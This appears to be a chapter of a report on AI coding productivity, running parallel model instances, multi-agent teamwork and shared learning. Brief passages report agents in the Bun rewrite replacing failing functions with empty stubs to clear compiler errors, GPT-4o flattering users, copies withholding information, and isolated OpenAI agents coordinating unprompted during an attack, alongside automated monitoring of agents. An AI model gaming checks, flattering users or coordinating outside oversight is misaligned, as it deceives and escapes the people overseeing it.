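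*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable, since the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

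The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company in that time, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. They used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more.

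The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and more productive developers may have used them more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, but neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

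Reviewing did not speed up to match. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
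| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain because fewer people understand it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

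The effect also varied with the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories that the company had created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that such differences may help explain why earlier studies disagree. In trials on isolated tasks, AI made developers 21–56% faster, but early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower on mature projects.

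### From code to released software

A merged pull request is only a step towards a program that someone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, as well as agents that work alongside the developer and agents that carry out a whole task on their own. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

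| Output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain in lines of code disappears before release, but this drop from 17.3 to 2.8 is hard to interpret because lines of code are a poor measure of value and AI tools may write longer code for the same purpose. The drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases is better evidence of a bottleneck. It isn't conclusive, because the release figures cover only the much smaller group who had released something in the weeks before adoption. The study also covers only public code, and its agent users adopted the tools in 2025, before the current models existed. When the researchers applied the same method to two coding products without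 AI, they found very small effects, which makes it less likely that the method created the gains.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing. If AI multiplies one stage's output by A, the next stage's output rises by a factor of (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ as the share of the job that gets faster.

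They estimate that σ is only 0.25, which makes the bottleneck tighter. With θ at 0.8 and A at 50, output at the next stage rises about 1.7-fold instead of 4.6-fold, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. But the formula holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Developers who save time on writing can spend some of it on reviewing, so 1.7 is probably too low for a team that reorganises its work.

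Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

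As of late 2026, models can therefore only partly turn fast output into equally fast work. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks that still require people will become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. The company that He and colleagues studied had already started automating such tasks late in the study, when it began letting software approve some pull requests without waiting for a person.

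## Copies and parallel instances

A provider can run many instances of a model at once, even when it cannot make one instance finish a job sooner. But every running copy needs expensive chips, and copies of one model tend to fail at the same things.

### Saving, branching and moving an instance

To copy a model, a developer duplicates its weights file and loads the duplicate into another group of chips. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second could send Mistral Large 4's terabyte of weights in 80 seconds. To continue training the copy, the developer also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. These averages make the file several times as large.

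Because all instances share these weights, saving one of them means saving only what distinguishes it from the others.

| Part of the saved state | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Text in the context window | The instance has to start its task again |
| KV cache | The software computes it again from the text, which takes time but loses nothing |
| Settings and random numbers for picking tokens | The restored instance may continue in different words |
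| An agent's files, notes and running programs | The agent continues from text that no longer matches its machine |

The cache takes up far more space than the text. Suppose a model has 80 layers and its cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. The cache then takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, while the text takes up less than one megabyte. During a long pause, a provider can delete the cache and recompute it later from the saved text.

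A chatbot waiting for its user's reply is already paused, because the chips do no work for it until more text arrives. Moving an instance to another server that holds the same weights only requires sending its text or its cache. A provider can also branch an instance by starting several new ones from the same saved text. For example, an agent that has spent an hour studying a program could become five agents that each start from that work and try a different repair.

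Restoring an agent is harder because part of its state lies outside the model. Prisma, which hosts applications, met this problem with ordinary software. Its service shuts down idle applications and restores them when needed. In its tests with Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, a restored application still counted its dead database connections as live, so new queries waited indefinitely for a free connection and no error appeared. An agent restored in the middle of a task might likewise depend on an expired login or a file that has since changed. Branching also cannot undo an email the agent has already sent. As of late 2026, saving and branching are therefore present for conversations, but only partial for agents that change things outside the model.

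### The hardware a running copy needs

Storing a copy of a frontier model costs far less than running it. At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 needs at least six B200 chips just to hold its weights. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about a sixtieth of them at a time. It could read the rest from disk as needed, but at 5 gigabytes a second, reading the 52 gigabytes of weights used for each token would take more than ten seconds. Someone who copied the file would still need specialised hardware to get useful work from it.

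Batching lets many instances share one copy of the weights on a server, so each extra instance needs only its own cache and some of the chips' time. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave about 440 gigabytes of that for caches. Each token takes a third of a megabyte of cache, so there is room for about 13 instances with 100,000 tokens of context each, or about 130 with 10,000.

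This arrangement makes it hard to say how many AI systems exist. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) points out that one model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. We would count one system if we went by hardware and a hundred if we went by conversations. He also notes that anyone counting individuals has to decide how to treat systems that can move between machines or split into branches.

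### How many digital workers OpenAI could run

Another approach is to count work instead of systems. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that GPT-5 could do. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day by the number one person processes in a working day.

Epoch used two methods to estimate how many tokens GPT-5 produced per day. The first started from OpenAI's computing power for inference, which was equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic levels of use. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active weights. At two operations per weight, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method started from the roughly 4 billion messages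 ChatGPT sent each day. Epoch assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for developers who build on the model, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

The human side of the calculation is much less certain. Epoch assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch also used results from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents do long tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so matching a person's eight-hour day would take eight times as many.

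| What counts as one worker | Daily amount per worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Epoch's combination of these | | 7 million |
| A brain's computing power | about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations | about 100,000 |

The 90% confidence interval around the estimate of 7 million digital workers runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch also writes of "tens of millions of workers", meaning people whose jobs AI might affect. Both figures can be right because AI can take over part of a job. If it did a tenth of each job, 7 million digital workers could affect 70 million people. An hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when an engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does, so employers have a strong reason to hand over such tasks.

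The much lower figure in the last row comes from assuming that a digital worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, which Epoch puts at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch says this result is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, which is closer to the result based on thinking speed.

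The brain-based method gives so few workers because GPT-5 needs far less computation than the method assumes for a brain. At the human thinking speed that Epoch assumes, about eight tokens a second, GPT-5 would use between 1 and 5 trillion operations a second, at most half a percent of the brain figure. The brain figure is also very uncertain. With Lawrence's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second for simulating a brain, the same chips would support only about 100 workers. The token counts are a better guide because they are based on what a model uses on real tasks.

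OpenAI has since acquired many more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing power that year for inference. If every other assumption stays the same, the estimate of 7 million digital workers rises to about 13 million. The five largest developers in Epoch's data together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. If all five devoted half to inference and used them as efficiently as OpenAI, they could run about 45 million digital workers. Both estimates still assume a model that needs as much computation per token as GPT-5, and current models may need more or less.

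In these estimates, a digital worker is a day's worth of human output, not a running instance. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each instance wrote 64 tokens a second around the clock, OpenAI would have needed only about 3.4 million instances running at once.

### How many agents companies run

Developers have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic's main internal platform ran about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which cites a company post. An automated monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out. It covered more than a billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each agent, and blocked one in 47,000.

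People see very little of the work Anthropic's agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that another automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. Anthropic can run this many agents at once only because it has also automated most of the monitoring.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, company staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly ran more than 60 hours of work a day on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. That takes at least two and a half agents running around the clock, or seven or eight throughout an eight-hour day. The hours measure running time, not how long a person would have needed for the same work or how much of it was useful. OpenAI staff also probably use Codex more than most people do.

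These figures support the conclusion that, as of late 2026, the advantage of running many instances on separate tasks is present. That conclusion does not extend to using many instances on a single hard task.

### When more attempts help

The simplest way to use several instances on one problem is to let each try it separately. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Ten attempts use ten times as much compute as one, but they can finish in the same time if they run in parallel.

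A model with the same average score may gain less from repeated attempts. Suppose half the tasks on a test are impossible for the model and it succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. It still scores 30% with one attempt per task, but no number of attempts can raise the score above 50%.

| Attempts per task | Every task has a 30% chance | Half impossible, half at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
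| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

For a given average score, repeated attempts help most when all the tasks are equally hard for the model, because extra attempts add little on tasks that it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. To know how much copies will help, a developer therefore has to measure the model's success rate on each task over several runs.

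Copies often fail together because they have the same weights and usually see the same material. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in about two thirds of the trials with the misleading document on top. If eleven copies each independently chose the wrong one of two answers at that rate, a majority vote would be wrong about 88% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy. Giving each instance different instructions or sources, or using different models, may make their errors less alike, although the trick against KataGo also worked on some separately trained programs.

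A correct attempt is useful only if someone can recognise it. A user who picks at random from ten answers is still right only 30% of the time, but a user with a perfect checker, such as a program that tests whether a number solves an equation, is right 97% of the time.

Most checkers are imperfect, so more attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a task the model cannot do, the checker will accept at least one of ten wrong answers about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt. The user then gets a convincing wrong answer instead of learning that the model failed. As of late 2026, repeated attempts are a partial advantage, improving results when the model can sometimes solve the task and a reliable check exists.

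### The rewriting of Bun

Dividing a large job among instances is more ambitious than having them all try the same thing. In May 2026, Sumner, the creator of the program Bun, used about 64 instances at a time to translate all of it into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner had reasons to present it favourably, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

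Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun often released memory too early, twice or never, which caused crashes and leaks. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these errors. Sumner estimated that translating Bun to Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code well about a year. The team would never have stopped its other work for that long.

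He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate each pattern in the old code, and the model wrote up the results as a guide. Other instances went through every data field in the program to work out how long the field's memory had to stay available. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes in separate context windows, without the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner thinks that an instance, like a human author, is inclined to approve its own code. In one case, a reviewer found that new code the compiler had accepted released a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

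The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because instances working in the same folder ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished changes. Giving each instance its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and divided the instances among four copies, 16 to each. At their fastest, the instances wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

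Fixing the program's structure then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. The software grouped them by the part of the program they came from and divided them among the instances. Some instances removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Others wrote long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both problems stopped within hours. Many instances had the same bad habit because they shared weights, but he could correct all of them with one change to their instructions.

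Two days after the tests first ran on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The full suite passed on all six supported platforms on 14 May, and Sumner merged the new version after 11 days. He checked that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The suite made about 1.39 million individual checks on one version of Linux alone.

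The work used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of cached input and 690 million tokens of output. At Anthropic's public prices, this would have cost about $165,000. If 64 instances ran throughout, each wrote about 11 tokens a second on average, far below a model's normal writing speed. They also read code and waited for slow disks, the compiler and the tests. The busiest hour, on 6 May, produced 695 recorded changes. On 10 May, when few failing tests remained, no hour produced more than six. Extra copies would probably have made little difference by then.

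### Whether the tests were good enough

The new version introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and updated a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust's equivalent removes such checks from the version that users receive. This removed the update too, and the fault did not appear in the version that developers test with. The reviewers may have missed such errors because they were copies of the model that wrote the code, but a tired human reviewer could easily have missed them too.

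*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) makes the strongest criticism of the project. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, so he isn't neutral either. He asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old code. The regressions show that he has a point. But the new code is also checked by the Rust compiler, and the old code had no such check. The check is weaker in the roughly 4% of the new code that Sumner says is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules. A close translation also keeps much of the old design, so it has fewer opportunities for new errors than a program written from scratch.

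Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the translation itself. Kelley argues that the team could have reduced the program's size without changing languages, and according to Bun's release announcement, some of the later savings in memory and processor time came from changes in memory management.

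The job was unusually easy to divide and check. The old program specified what nearly every line of the new one should do, so instances could translate files separately without agreeing on a design. The compiler and tests produced long lists of errors that software could divide among the instances. The tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on both versions without changes. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that a team repeating the exercise would need similarly thorough tests, a willingness to spend heavily on tokens and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Sumner filled that role, watching the output for most of the 11 days and changing the instructions whenever the instances went wrong.

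## Coordination between copies and shared learning

The instances that translated Bun rarely had to agree on anything. Sotala and Bostrom expected more of copies, in two ways. Minds with identical goals would work together without conflict, and all copies could have whatever one of them learned. Copies could have either advantage without the other, for example by sharing everything they learn but still interfering with each other's work.

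### Ten copies and a free favour

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested co-operation in a setting designed to make it as easy as possible. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds. Each copy started with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Copies lost nothing by asking for a piece or sending one, since the sender kept it too. The researchers told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue, but only the copy that completed a task earned the revenue from it.

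A simple program that always asked, always shared and submitted each task as soon as it was finished completed 204 tasks. The researchers used this result as the ceiling for comparing eight models. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. When software answered all the requests, they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

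| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the tasks, because it reached 95% of the ceiling once it no longer had to rely on its copies to share information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information although they gained nothing by it. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in normal play. Its score fell sharply only when software sent it every possible request, and the number of requests may itself have changed its behaviour.

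All eight models are now old, and eight are too few to show how co-operation relates to general ability. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that identical weights and instructions are enough for perfect co-operation. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the scores of those that played badly.

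### One agent or several

Copies that are willing to cooperate may still do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, usually of three agents. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. The fourth had both a coordinator and discussion among the agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools, task instructions and total computing budget.

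The experiments covered 260 combinations across six sets of tasks and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 9.2% gain on web navigation is only 2.9 percentage points.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
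|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. The planning tasks, in which an agent crafts an object in Minecraft, are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although any of them could have seen the recipe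 and the inventory at once. Their messages to each other used up budget that the single agent used for the task.

### Where extra agents stop helping

In the equation Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, adding agents tends to do more harm than good.

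The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same task set. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. But it failed on office work, where debating teams did slightly better than single agents even though single agents succeeded 63% of the time.

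*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) also tested three later models on web navigation. The best kind of team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. These results fit the general pattern that weaker single agents gain more from a team. However, the study's equation had predicted that teams combining a coordinator with discussion would work best for all three models, and they did not work best for any of them.

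The same study estimates that, with a fixed computation budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each get too little to reason well. The number of turns grows as 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, so ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. But most of the data come from small teams, and in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

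*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also found a best team size. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer. With the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024, performance typically rose and then fell as the team grew from one agent to eight. The small versions never performed better in a team than alone.

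In one test, Qwen2.5 answered 61% of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers added filler text to keep the total length constant, so longer conversations alone don't explain the decline from four agents to eight. But they used 17 questions and ran each three times, so the scores were 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The best number of agents for any one subject is therefore very uncertain.

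### Why teams of copies fail

Dividing a job usually means dividing the information it needs. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent part of the data for a computing problem and required every agent to submit the answer for the whole. The easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, only require collecting a result from each agent. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. The paper tested DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next in teams of 2 to 100 agents.

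DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average success rate of 37%. It reached 62% on the easiest problems and 12% on the hardest. No team of 50 or more agents solved any of the hardest problems. The problems themselves were not the main obstacle, since GPT-OSS-120B's success rate was 15–49% lower when two agents split the data than when one agent had all of it.

Liu and colleagues argue that agents usually gather enough information but fail to combine it. On the easiest problems, 62% of DeepSeek's answers were exactly right and 88% were at least close. The near misses fit this explanation, though they don't prove that the agents had all the information they needed. All three models are open-weight and date from 2025, so current frontier models may do better.

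Teams can avoid this problem by sharing everything, but then every agent has to read the same material. Suppose n agents speak in turn for three rounds, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They write 3n messages, and an agent reads all the earlier messages before writing each one, for a total of 3n(3n − 1)/2 readings. Two agents need 15 readings and eight need 276, so four times as many agents do about 18 times as much reading.

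Agents also make conflicting assumptions. If one writes dates with the day first and another expects the month first, each half of a program may pass its own tests but the whole may still fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, identifies unclear instructions and misalignment between agents as frequent causes. It notes that researchers knew of similar problems decades before language models. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone when coding.

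Finally, an error spreads if nobody checks it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents worked separately had no step for comparing answers. The researchers estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in these teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Teams of separate agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53%. Coordinators were most useful for catching omissions, reducing errors from forgotten facts to about 8%, from 16–25% with a single agent.

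### Teams that improved as they grew

Some teams in 2026 avoided several of these problems through better organisation. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of short messages. An agent can publish a finding with links to the earlier ones it used, search the store, or open a message by its address. Each search returns a limited number of messages, so an agent doesn't have to read more per search as the group grows. Agents don't assign each other work or wait for each other.

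The software ranks messages by how well they match the search and by a weight, s, that depends on how other agents use them. When a new message cites an old one, the old one's weight rises to s + α(1 − s), where α is a fraction, and all weights shrink steadily over time. Useful findings therefore rise in the results without anyone judging them directly. Removing this weight lowered the accuracy of eight agents on a web research test from 60% to 41%.

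The largest gains came from a task in which agents search software manuals for 20 planted contradictions. With Claude Sonnet 5, one agent found 10.6% of them and eight found 57.5%. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, on an easier version, one agent found 4.1% and 128 found 50.9%. The scoring didn't penalise false reports, which might favour large groups. But groups that debated or shared one set of notes were scored the same way and never found more than 7%.

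Adding agents also increased the computing power used, whereas Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed. At roughly equal cost on the web research test, eight Claude agents with the store scored 79.8%, compared with 72.0% for four that couldn't communicate. The store also helps an agent keep track of its own work. Four Qwen agents scored 38.0% without it, 46.8% when each could read only its own messages, and 55.1% when they could read everyone's. Sharing therefore accounts for about half the gain. On a set of mathematical proofs, 16 agents achieved most of the improvement, and 128 did little better.

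Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a larger project in February 2026. Sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language, about 100,000 lines long, that could build the Linux kernel. Each instance claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, so that others would choose something else. This worked while there were many separate failing tests. But building the kernel was one big task, so all the instances ran into the same error and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and leaving a random selection for the new one, so that different instances found different errors.

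The compiler and Bun projects both depended on a person who designed the process and on extensive automatic tests. But METR's August 2026 investigation found that during the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated and acted together without being told to. As of late 2026, co-operation between copies improves results when the work divides well and the harness limits what each agent has to read, but copies don't work together reliably just because they are copies.

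### How copies pool learning during training

Developers can train a language model on many copies at once and average their corrections, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five. Each copy i bases its correction on a gradient, gᵢ, computed from its own batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one number per weight that shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The training program averages the lists from all N copies and changes the weights θ in every copy by the same amount:

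θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

Here η sets the step size. If the batches are equally large, the average gradient equals the gradient from all the examples together. Every copy therefore learns as if it had processed all the examples, and the copies are identical again before the next step.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers shared learning between copies a major advantage of digital minds over people. In his lectures, he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a large network can exchange billions or trillions of bits at a time. Two people can't average the connections in their brains, because no two brains are wired alike. Instead, one person has to describe what they know, and the other has to work out which changes to their own connections would produce the same knowledge.

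A gradient for the roughly one trillion weights of Mistral Large 4, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second could send it in 160 seconds. A person speaking ten sentences a minute, at 100 bits a sentence, would need about 30,000 years to convey that many bits.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. A gradient can contain trillions of bits even if the copy has learned very little. For example, if a checker marks an attempt only right or wrong, its verdict adds at most one bit of information, but the resulting gradient has a number for every weight. Much of what a sentence conveys also depends on what the listener already knows, as in Lawrence's story of the kettle. Still, gradients let copies combine small lessons that nobody could put into words, drawn from millions of examples.

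The method also requires the copies to have the same structure and nearly the same weights, so Claude and Gemini cannot average their gradients. One model can learn from another's answers, which is called distillation, but this is closer to how a student learns from a teacher.

### What deployed copies share

After deployment, an instance normally computes no gradients, so copies mostly share what they learn as text. A coding agent can leave notes in a project's files about how to run the tests or which approach failed, and the next instance reads them before it starts. A skill file is a more formal version that contains instructions for a type of task, sometimes with small programs, and the harness loads it when the task comes up. Anthropic introduced such files for Claude in October 2025. Once someone has written a good skill file, thousands of instances can use it immediately.

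Text carries far less information than a gradient. If a model chooses from about 130,000 possible tokens, each token holds at most 17 bits, so a 2,000-token skill file holds at most 34,000 bits. The file also takes up room in the context window, and an instance may misread or ignore it. But people can read, correct or delete a skill file, which they cannot do with a change spread over a trillion weights. Kim and colleagues mention an emerging approach that could be a middle way, in which models exchange their internal activity directly instead of turning it into words.

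A developer can add experience to a model's weights by training a new version on records of use. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, and they exclude business customers' conversations by default. The developer selects useful records, trains and tests the new version, and releases it to everyone. It may not select the record of a particular conversation, and if it does, the lesson may take months to reach other instances this way.

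Pooling also spreads mistakes to every copy at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said the ratings had probably weakened other training signals that had kept this tendency in check.

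At least one product updates its weights much faster. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor's developer said that it trained Tab on whether users accepted its suggestions, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next took only 1.5 to 2 hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. Tab is unusually well suited to this kind of training because it handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and users accept or reject each suggestion within seconds. When a general assistant drafts a business plan, its developer may never learn whether the plan worked.

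Tab also does only one kind of work, so it doesn't count as a general model. Shared learning in frontier models is therefore partial as of late 2026. Deployed copies can share written knowledge almost immediately, but what they learn usually reaches the weights only when the developer trains and releases a new version.

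## Breadth of expertise in a single model

Each copy of a model starts out with knowledge of more fields than any person could study, although copies are slow to share what they learn in use. The same weights can answer a medical question and then a legal one, while a doctor who needs legal advice has to find a lawyer.

### How many fields end up in one set of weights

In pretraining, a single batch may contain parts of a chemistry paper, a court ruling and a repair manual. Predicting the next token in each takes some knowledge of its subject, and all of that knowledge goes into the same weights. Grammar, arithmetic and the ability to follow an argument improve predictions in nearly every subject, so the model doesn't have to learn them separately for each. Facts that matter in only one subject still compete for the model's limited capacity.

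The experts in a mixture-of-experts model do not specialize in subjects such as chemistry or law. Mistral's researchers found that their Mixtral model, released in December 2023, used much the same experts for biology papers as for philosophy papers.

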